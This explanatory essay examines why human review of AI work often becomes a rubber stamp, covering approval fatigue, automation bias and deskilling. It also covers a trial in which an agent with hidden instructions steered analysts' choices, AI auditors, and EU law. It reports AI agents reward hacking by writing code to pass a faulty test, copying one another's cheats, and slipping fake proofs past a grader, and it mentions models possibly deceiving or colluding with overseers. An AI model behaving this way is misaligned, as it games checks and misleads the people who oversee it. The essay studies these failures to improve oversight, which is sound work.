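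These figures don't show that Claude needed people to do the planning, because nobody compared the sessions with ones that Claude planned alone. Claude also judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so someone who gives clear instructions might score well on both. More importantly, the study covers only interactive sessions, which by definition include a person. Anthropic says that the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity. People could keep making 70% of the planning decisions in interactive sessions while more work moved to sessions without them. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

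### Waiting for a person

Amdahl's law is already visible inside Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need an estimated half of their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees instead turn to "meta-work", building tools that show what the agents are doing and monitoring the process as a whole.

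It is less clear how much time the agents lose. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes 80% of the delays in Claude sessions to waiting for human input. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that the agent is idle for 80% of an interactive session. If that is right, removing the waits would make sessions five times faster. But an idle agent costs far less than an idle employee, so letting it wait may be sensible.

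Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, so agents haven't simply freed people from talking to each other. This may be because agents get more done, which gives people more to coordinate, or because the company has grown.

Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted AI tools, which is good evidence of augmentation. The company also closed more sales per salesperson. Its hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical knowledge and carrying out plans. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to Dominguez. If people learn to judge senior work by doing junior work, the company may be using up a supply of judgement that it isn't replacing.

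Anthropic is an unusual employer, with early access to its own models and strong reasons to use them. Its *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI. The companies were all customers, so they can't represent employers in general. Margondai and colleagues, writing in July, found that the shift towards specifying and overseeing work showed up in experiments but barely in labour-market data.

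### Institutions and the pace of change

Rules and habits can also keep people in the work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace. In their main example, medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so patients would not get new drugs as fast as AI designs them. Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier version of the argument, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), notes that adoption can trail invention by decades, largely for safety reasons.

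They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. This agrees with Epoch's results and gives a second reason to expect slow change, because a company can't safely remove its reviewers if it has no other way to tell good work from bad.

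The case for slow change is persuasive, but slow change doesn't ensure that humans keep contributing. Clinical trials take time partly because researchers must wait to see whether a drug harms anyone, and a collective made only of AI would have to wait too. Other delays may be unnecessary. Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve every bottleneck, and ask whether computer simulation could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. Any such reform could remove someone who was only slowing the work down or someone who was catching mistakes.

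A hospital or government that insists on careful human review may also lose business or influence to competitors that don't, which is part of the worry about gradual disempowerment. A law can prevent this by requiring review everywhere, but it is much easier to require a signature than attention. When every day of delay is expensive, institutions can comply most cheaply by signing without reading.

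## How reviewers become rubber stamps

A review can become a formality without anyone intending it. Reviewers who begin by reading everything may read less as requests pile up and nearly all of them prove harmless. Their approval records will look about the same either way, so only other evidence can show whether they still check anything.

### Why approval rates prove little

Suppose an AI agent sends a company 1,000 requests, such as to delete a file or pay an invoice, and 20 are bad. The table compares three people who might review them.

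| Reviewer | Requests approved | Bad requests stopped | Good requests stopped | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| Stops 42 at random | 958 | about 1 | about 41 | 94% |
| Reads carefully and stops 42 | 958 | 12 | 30 | 96% |

The reviewer who approves everything is right most often, because almost all the requests are good, but the company could replace that reviewer with automatic approval and lose nothing. Only the careful reviewer is useful, and stopping 30 good requests to catch 12 bad ones is worth it if approving a bad request does more than 2.5 times as much harm as stopping a good one.

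The careful reviewer and the random one approve the same number of requests, so the approval rate doesn't distinguish them. Two other rates do: c, the share of bad requests a reviewer stops, and f, the share of good requests a reviewer stops. The careful reviewer has c = 60% and f = 3.1%. The random reviewer stops 4.2% of both kinds, and the one who approves everything stops none. A rubber stamp's approval doesn't depend on whether the work is sound, which means that c = f.

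In real work nobody knows c, because nobody knows how many bad requests the reviewer missed. Planting some bad requests makes it possible to estimate c. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags and recording how many the screeners notice. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends the same test to any executive who counts human review as a safeguard.

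The test needs a fair number of planted errors. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 39% to 78%, while catching 120 out of 200 narrows the range to 53% to 67%. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Someone also has to record f, because a reviewer who stops everything will catch every planted error.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show that, since most commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too.

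A research company paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, then late in a long session they were barely more likely to stop a dangerous command than a safe one.

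The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than people at work. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, though not what for, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic had a reason to publish results in which human review did badly, because it was explaining why it wanted to ask users for fewer approvals. Even if the true catch rate were several times higher, it would still be alarming.

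Reading a prompt takes a few seconds and almost never changes the answer, so reviewers get used to answering without reading. The more harmless prompts they see, the stronger the habit becomes. Reviewers who approve longer documents face the same pressure.

### Automation bias and justified trust

People miss a machine's mistakes not only from fatigue but also from automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. They follow wrong advice, and they overlook things because the machine overlooked them.

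Skill doesn't reliably protect reviewers from becoming rubber stamps. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. Six is a small group, but the result makes sense, since the best readers had the most to lose by letting the software direct their attention. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* describes another study, in which researchers deliberately biased a diagnostic AI tool and had hundreds of clinicians use it to work out why patients had severe breathing problems. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, even though the tool explained its answers.

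People don't always defer to machines, however. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) reports an experiment in which education experts graded students' work with the help of recommended grades. The recommendations were identical, but some experts believed they came from an AI system and others from a person. When a recommendation seemed too harsh, experts who thought it came from AI corrected it more strongly. This is the opposite of deference, but it isn't good reviewing either, because the experts were reacting to a label that had nothing to do with whether the grade was right.

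Approving something without checking it can also be sensible. A restaurant owner may sign for a delivery without opening the crates because the supplier has been honest for years. If she still weighs one crate a week, and would start opening them all if that crate came up short, her trust is justified because it depends on evidence. On most days she does what a rubber stamp would do, and the difference appears only when the supplier starts to cheat.

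*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested whether physicians notice when an AI system becomes unreliable. As Neely reports, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system. The researchers lowered the system's reliability in stages, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) said without being asked that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

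These physicians still used some judgement about individual patients rather than purely rubber-stamping the AI's answers. If the AI was wrong every time in the last stage, anyone who always followed it would have got nothing right, and they got more than half of the cases right. But most of them failed to notice the pattern, and noticing it is what would have justified their trust in the AI on the cases they didn't question.

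The experiment tested one skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly. The abruptness makes the result more worrying, because a sudden failure should be easier to notice than a slow decline. But a doctor at work might learn from later tests that the AI's diagnoses were wrong, and could also discuss them with colleagues.

### The ironies of automation

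The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft that researchers still cite in arguments about AI. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask those same people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out several problems with this arrangement:

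- People can't keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour when they are watching something on which very little happens.
- Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has only been watching will be out of practice when the machine fails. Taking over also needs more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.
- If the machine makes decisions because it is better at them than people are, the person who has to check those decisions may have no good way to judge them.

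These problems get worse as machines improve. Suppose the AI agent in the earlier example improves so that only one request in 1,000 is bad, instead of 20. The careful reviewer is as skilled as before, but now catches an average of 0.6 bad requests per 1,000 while still stopping about 31 good ones. The review is now worth having only if a bad request does at least 50 times as much harm as a wrongly stopped good one, up from 2.5 times. The reviewer also gets less practice, because someone who handles 200 requests a day would see about one bad request a week instead of four a day.

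So a reviewer who stops reading may be responding reasonably to better AI. That is fine for requests that can do little harm, but it is a serious problem for those that could, in rare cases, cause a disaster. Those requests are still worth reviewing, even though the reviewer's daily experience suggests they aren't.

The best-known recent evidence that skills fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of about a fifth.

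The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Three months is a surprisingly short time for experts to lose a skill, so they may instead have lost a habit of attention, which they could perhaps recover quickly. Either loss would weaken oversight, because the doctor has to find any growth the AI misses, and these doctors had apparently become worse at finding growths unaided.

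For most other kinds of expert work, loss of skill is still more a predicted risk than an observed effect. For example, the Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay warning that automating routine research tasks could weaken the training of future scientists.

### Explanations that persuade

One popular remedy is to have the AI explain its reasons, so that reviewers can spot bad reasoning. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a test of this by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. They asked 228 experienced evaluators to screen real entries to a competition for socially useful innovations. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to accept or reject each entry, and some saw the same recommendation with a written explanation.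 The researchers then compared the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel.

Recommendations without explanations improved the evaluators' decisions. Adding explanations made evaluators more likely to follow the AI, but their decisions were no better than those made without AI. The explanations were especially persuasive when the AI recommended rejection, so evaluators turned down more entries that the expert panel would have accepted. They also overruled the AI less often when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that evaluators were reading the explanation instead of checking the entry themselves.

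An explanation helps a reviewer only if it is easier to check than the decision itself. A reviewer can check a proof step by step, but a fluent paragraph about why a charity's plan is unrealistic is no easier to check than the decision, and a language model can write an equally fluent one for the other side. The paragraph also may not describe how the model reached its recommendation. The expert panel can be wrong too, so some of the rejected entries may have deserved rejection, but the panel's errors wouldn't explain why the same recommendations helped more without the explanations.

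People can be content with advice that harms them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and some of these also used well-known persuasion tactics. The hidden instruction multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by about five to eight.

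| Decisions | Called the neutral adviser helpful | Called the two misaligned advisers helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 97.5% | 86.8% and 78.9% |
| Emotional | 87.2% | 86.5% and 75.6% |

For emotional decisions, one of the misaligned advisers got almost the same rating as the neutral one. These people were asking for help, and nobody had told them to look for errors, so this wasn't a direct test of reviewers. But the results mean a company can't use satisfaction surveys to find out whether its staff are catching bad advice.

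### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

All of these experiments used tasks with right and wrong answers, or at least better and worse ones, but much expert work has no such answers. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that experts are usually assumed to make the important choices even when an agent does the work, and that several choices are often reasonable. In October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomised trial in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* that tested whether experts actually make the important choices.

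The researchers recruited 50 people who work in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. The cooperative wanted to know whether to expand or end the service. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, its board had set the threshold at a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

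Each analyst had to make five decisions, and both options were defensible each time. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare how farms changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
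| How to weight them | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Expand it |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The analysts didn't know this, and none guessed it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, says the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, never falsify data, and switch sides if the data clearly favoured the other option.

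On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Reversing the agent's position changed the share of analysts who chose a given option by 72 percentage points. Among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, compared with about 7% when it agreed.

The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean moved that decision by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the lean had no effect). With only 50 analysts making one recommendation each, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the true effect could also be close to zero.

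The agent may still have affected the recommendation indirectly, because an analyst's choices about what to measure and how determine whether the estimate passes the board's threshold. In an unplanned analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the leans on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. I would give this result less weight than the 86%, because unplanned analyses of small samples often find patterns that don't replicate.

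The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. But when the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Experts have long had this blind spot. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which false asking prices swayed estate agents' valuations of houses as much as students'. The students admitted this influence, but the estate agents mostly said they had relied on the property and their own judgement.

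The trial supports only limited conclusions. The researchers told the agent to take sides, and they used one task with invented data. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and just under a third had two years' experience or less. They also had no stake in the fictional farms. Accepting a sensible suggestion is reasonable when both options are defensible and there is only an hour to work. An economist with ten years' experience working with farmers might have argued back more often.

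According to 凤凰网, 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and the median time was 65 minutes rather than 90. This comparison wasn't randomized, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. But an agent could remove most of an analyst's errors and also make most of the analyst's choices.

### Why choices with no right answer matter

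The analysts' deference matters even though neither option was a mistake, because people often set the aims through choices like these. Suppose the cooperative has 80 small farms that together grow 20% of its crops, and 20 large farms that grow the other 80%. The advice service raises output by 5% on the small farms and 1% on the large ones. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is 4.2% and the service passes the board's threshold. If farms count by how much they produce, the gain is 1.8% and it fails. Both calculations are correct. Choosing between them means deciding whether the cooperative exists to help its members or to grow more food, and the members should decide that.

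In the trial, a coin flip decided this choice most of the time. The analysts signed the reports, and a reviewer looking for errors would have found none in either version. The analysts mostly fail the steering test, which is whether the outcome would have changed if the person had wanted something else. Many may not have wanted anything in particular. KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

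Planted errors can't detect this kind of deference, since there is no error to plant. An organisation can instead test whether its experts make their own choices by randomly varying what the AI favours and seeing whether the experts' decisions change to match.

Even outside the laboratory, where nobody assigns them a side, agents have preferences of a kind. When the researchers ran the agent without instructions to favour either side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A thousand cooperatives using it could all weight their farms the same way without any of their members having discussed it. 凤凰网 reports the researchers' warning that this could create a false consensus, in which many teams appear to have reached the same conclusion independently. It could also affect AI safety research if researchers let the AI systems they evaluate decide how the evaluation is done.

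Expertise seems to help reviewers catch an agent's mistakes more than it helps them judge its choices. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) studied 20 professionals who used an AI agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid work. The experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent produced. In the trial of 50 analysts, by contrast, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. The two studies are small and used different tasks, but their findings are compatible. An expert can recognise an invalid method, but knowing statistics doesn't settle whether small farms should count as much as large ones.

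### Whether the design of agents is to blame

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the design of AI agents turns reviewers into rubber stamps. If they are right, the same people could review better with agents designed differently.

Some of the evidence supports them. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but, as Anthropic notes, reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. Users see a plan before the work starts, when it is easy to change, and they probably have an opinion about it. A rejection doesn't prove that the plan was bad, because the user may have wanted something else. But rejecting a plan for that reason is still steering, and users clearly do more of it when the agent consults them about plans than about commands.

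People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, most commonly to supply missing technical context or a correction. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when needed, which is a better use of limited attention. However, nobody planted errors in their sessions, so it is unclear how many dangerous actions they would catch. People who keep using a product for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up.

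In the trial of 50 analysts, the agent influenced them by arguing honestly for one side and rarely explaining why a competent analyst might prefer the other. Herdagdelen and colleagues therefore propose that agents should give the best argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before offering their own.

Asking for the person's view first has a mixed record. It is a form of cognitive forcing, a set of techniques that make people think before they see the AI's answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) summarises earlier experiments in which these techniques significantly reduced over-reliance on AI, although people liked them less and some of the techniques took more time. But in the heart-sounds experiment, Neely reports, physicians who gave their own view first did no better overall. In the final stage,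 when the AI had failed completely, they got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The groups were small and the difference may be partly luck. Still, the result counts against treating the technique as a general solution, and asking physicians for their view first was no substitute for telling them that the system had broken.

Reviewers also respond to what happens to them when they disagree, so agent design can't be the whole explanation. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports research that found doctors who overrule an AI system may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Doctors who know this have a reason to agree with the AI, and changing its interface wouldn't remove that reason. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that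 absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame when the system fails, even if they had little power to prevent it. A reviewer can therefore remain accountable for a result after losing any real influence over it.

Another possibility is to stop asking people to review every case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by a scholar named Price to make medical AI depend less on overstretched clinicians by having experts check random samples of its work over time. In the example of 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad, a random sample of 50 would contain about one bad request, so spot checks would let nearly all the bad ones through. But if the agent broke down and 200 requests were bad, the sample would contain about 10, and an expert with time to read 50 requests properly would probably notice.

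## What makes a human check on AI effective

Spot checks can reveal that an agent has broken down, but they help only if someone can then work out what went wrong and stop it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person can do this reliably only if they have the power to change what happens (causal power), enough understanding of the situation (epistemic access), self-control and fitting intentions.

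### One clerk and 1,000 payments a day

Suppose a company's AI agent sends 1,000 payment requests a day to one clerk, who can approve or stop each of them.

| Condition | What it means | How the clerk could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the system does, or what happens as a result | The bank sends the money before she answers |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise a risk and the action that would avert it | She sees only the agent's summary of each invoice |
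| Self-control | She can choose an action, carry it out and keep her attention on the job | She has 29 seconds per request, for eight hours |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Her bonus depends on how fast she clears the queue |

Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option". Too little time can make a human check just as ineffective. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of someone who has to review 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, or 21 pages a minute.

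Measures that help with one condition can harm another. Making the clerk answer for her decisions may keep her attentive, but if she has to write a report only when she stops a payment, she has a reason to approve payments. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests making the job more satisfying, since someone who finds the work meaningful is more likely to want to do it well.

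According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. On this account, a clerk who has 29 seconds per request bears little moral responsibility for a fraud she missed, even if her signature makes her formally accountable. People in her position seem to feel this difference between responsibility and accountability. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants overseeing a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to the crash, if they had had no meaningful choice.

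The four conditions make a good checklist, but the hardest part is judging how much the person checking needs to know. A manager can give the clerk more time, a working stop button and a different bonus. It is much harder to ensure that she can recognise a mistake in work she couldn't have done herself, and this gets harder as AI improves.

### What to show the reviewer

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, tested how an AI system can help reviewers without taking over their judgement. They had people and an AI checker decide whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. This is a real oversight task, because developers use ratings like these to train and evaluate models.

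The AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. In the first round, 475 people from an online panel rated the same sentences without seeing any of the AI's work.

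| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Several people, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, except for 280 sentences on which people decided | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The 280 sentences were those on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI got 60.5% of them right, while the people's majority vote got 71.3%. Using the people's vote on these sentences adds about 30 correct answers and raises accuracy on the whole set by 1.6 percentage points. When people also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of these sentences.

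Jain and colleagues chose that form of help after comparing nine ways of presenting the AI's work with no help at all. Only the combination of search results and quotations significantly improved individual accuracy on the 280 sentences. Splitting the results by whether the AI's verdict was right shows why:

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
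| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

The full output helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so these effects largely cancelled out. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because a rater can read a quotation and reach a different conclusion. A wrong verdict gives the rater nothing to work from except the wrong answer.

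Seeing only the AI's verdict did no statistically significant harm to people's performance. They did worse when they also saw its reasoning or a confidence score, perhaps because this made the verdict more persuasive. When the AI argued both sides, people did about as well as with no help, possibly because they ignored it.

The benefit of showing evidence didn't last. In a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice, individuals working alone got 82.7% of all the sentences right. Letting people decide the uncertain cases still gave 90.3% accuracy, better than the AI alone, but the AI's evidence no longer helped them significantly. Showing them the AI's full output with a confidence score now made them less accurate. The practised raters could probably find good evidence themselves, so the AI's evidence helped them less and deferring to the AI hurt their accuracy more.

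These results are encouraging, with some reservations. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they report the results, which slightly overstates how well the combination performs, though it also beat the AI alone at a range of other cut-offs. More seriously, the overall figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, and that more than half of them (about 125) never reached a person because the AI was confident about those sentences.

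### Whether people make different mistakes

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people were more accurate than the AI on the cases where it was least confident. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same advantage in harder and more varied work, including science questions, long documents and detecting deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority vote of the people was right 49.9% of the time. Sending people the cases where the AI was less confident raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

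This gain was tiny for two reasons. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was a poor guide to which items those were. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy on its least confident items from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was right and by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

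Jain has since moved to Sampura Research, a non-profit set up to combine human and AI judgement in AI oversight. It argues for keeping people involved even if they are no better than AI overall. AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they check, and a future model might deliberately deceive or collude with them. A person who makes different mistakes could catch what they miss.

Sampura's October 2026 study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people with two AI models on 3,957 items, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. People's mistakes had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's, while the two models' mistakes had a correlation of 0.60 with each other. People's mistakes were more independent, but still far from uncorrelated. Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3% of the items right, and a majority vote of three people got 62.5%. Each was right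 on some items the other got wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have got 78.0% right.

Nobody has a reliable way to know which partner to believe. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and partners, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better partner alone, even when the best selection rule for each combination was chosen with hindsight.

Help from AI also made people's mistakes more like the AI's. Without help, people were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. When they saw its three most likely answers in random order, the figure fell to 20.6%. A different model and a different form of help had a similar effect. People working alone correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for people with the two kinds of help. This comparison wasn't designed to establish cause and effect, but it agrees with the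 earlier experiments. For an overseer, better average accuracy doesn't make up for missing more unsafe plans.

The amount people could improve on AI in this study may also not be typical. The researchers picked tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, because nobody can improve much on a model that is almost always right. So the study shows that people could add a lot in areas where AI is still unreliable, but it provides little evidence about areas where AI is reliable.

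### AI systems that check AI systems

No human reviewer could read everything that millions of AI agents produce. Evans and colleagues therefore want governments to have AI auditors of their own, built around values such as transparency, equity and due process. A labour department's AI might check whether a company's hiring algorithm disadvantages particular groups, and a court's AI might check the risk assessments that another branch of government uses. Without such auditors, they say, financial regulators would have to send business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate collusion between AI trading systems.

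One proposal for auditing the auditors is to have AI systems in different institutions check one another, as branches of government do, with people also involved in each institution. This works only if the auditors stay independent, which is difficult because AI agents can pick up bad behaviour from one another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among AI agents. The agents got programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing special code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the bad test. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who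 had seen only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it. It approved only one of 172 cheats, although it was the same model as the agents doing the work. That is promising for AI auditors, though how the reviewer handled honest work matters too. But rejecting the cheats didn't stop them from spreading, because other agents could still see how they worked in the shared record. Of the 172 agents who saw them there, 59 cheated as well.

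The timing of a check mattered a great deal. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet labelled the cheat, and 82% did if it had already accepted it. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. An audit after the first approval may therefore come too late to prevent most of the damage.

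The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so it would be risky to assume that one company's models will always be the honest ones.

Vaid tested one kind of cheating on one kind of task and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is less clear how strongly bad behaviour spreads in ordinary use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that seem to have passed on ways to cheat through a message board, but notes that they probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

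AI auditors also need power to act on what they find. tbreak, a technology site, describes a Google DeepMind study in which one of 100 agents found a way to get fake proofs past an automatic grader. In one run, the trick helped the group clear its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, by auditing the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these agents had epistemic access and fitting intentions but no causal power.

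The evidence supports using AI auditors to read work that people would never get to, provided the auditors judge it before other agents build on it and can remove what they reject. It doesn't show that the final check has to be human. The better argument for including people is that they are less likely than AI auditors to make the same mistakes as the agents, but this holds only to the extent that people can judge the work independently.

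### How the law recognises a token review

European law distinguishes real human involvement from the appearance of it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Official guidelines quoted by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employer has someone routinely apply a computer's results without influencing them, the decisions still count as solely automated.

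The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay, and banks use its scores when deciding on loans. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it made no difference that bank employees might be involved, because a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

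As a test of whether a reviewer is any good, this has the same weakness as an approval rate, because a careful loan officer would also follow accurate scores nearly every time. But the court was mainly deciding what protection applicants should have, and for that purpose it makes sense to look at which step determines the outcome. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, explains that people subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it, a right they would lose if the score didn't count as a decision. The law firm Michalsons notes that the court sent the case back to a German court to decide whether a national exemption allows this kind of scoring.

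The EU's AI Act puts more of the responsibility on whoever builds the system. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, and "remain aware" of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

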